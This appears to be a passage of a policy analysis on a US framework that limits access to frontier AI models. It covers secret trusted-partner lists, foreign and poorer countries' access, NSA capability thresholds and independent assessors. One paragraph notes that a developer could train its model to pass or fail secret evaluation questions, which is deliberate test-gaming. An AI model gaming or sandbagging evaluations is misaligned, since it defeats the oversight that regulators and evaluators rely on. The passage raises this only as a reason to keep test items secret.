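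The choice of trusted partners raises a more serious fairness problem. A security company with early access to a new model can find flaws and improve its products before its competitors see the model. RUSI warns that trusted-partner status could be commercially valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives early access before an election to its own party's national committee but not the other party's. Nobody has reported anything like that, but outsiders could not detect it while the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them remain secret.

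The government could publish its criteria and the number of partners by sector, size and country, even if officials keep partners' names private so that attackers do not target them. Anthropic named its eleven launch partners in April, so the names do not always need to be secret.

### Allies and poorer countries

Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. After the June shutdown, even close allies knew they could lose a model overnight.

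RUSI expects such uncertainty to push other countries to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. British companies have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many of these projects began for other reasons, so they are weak evidence that access restrictions caused the shift. But a hospital in Kenya that cannot get Mythos can download an open-weight model without any vetting, and the US framework has no influence over the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models.

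The US government can reply that it has a duty to protect Americans first, and that each foreign user makes it harder to keep a model from hostile states. This justifies checking foreign organisations carefully, but not excluding a whole country, because attackers who break into a foreign supplier can use it to reach American companies. Anthropic had admitted organisations in more than 15 countries by June, so broader access is practical.

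Organisations in poorer countries may also lack the money and staff to apply. A developer could reserve places for them and let a regional security team apply on behalf of several hospitals or utilities. RUSI also wants countries to agree on common standards for access. An organisation that passed one country's checks could then avoid repeating them in another.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot check

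The NSA sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. A threshold that is too low will needlessly delay ordinary models, while one that is too high will let a dangerous model escape review.

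Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because attackers could use them to measure and improve their own tools, and a developer could train its model to pass or fail. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, the kinds of ability that count or the way officials choose partners. The rules for security clearances and export licences are public. Anyone can read the definitions of Secret and Top Secret, though not the documents classified under them, and the Commerce Control List gives the technical limits that exporters must follow.

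The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, so they might be slow to criticise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would instead hire licensed private assessors, who would have a conflict of interest because the companies they judge would be paying them.

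Using both kinds of assessor would make bias in either direction easier to spot. The assessors could test the same models separately and report to Congress how often they disagreed with the NSA. The Federation would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work the partners do. A power company or software maintainer could then check whether it qualified and, if officials refused it, cite the criterion it believed it met.
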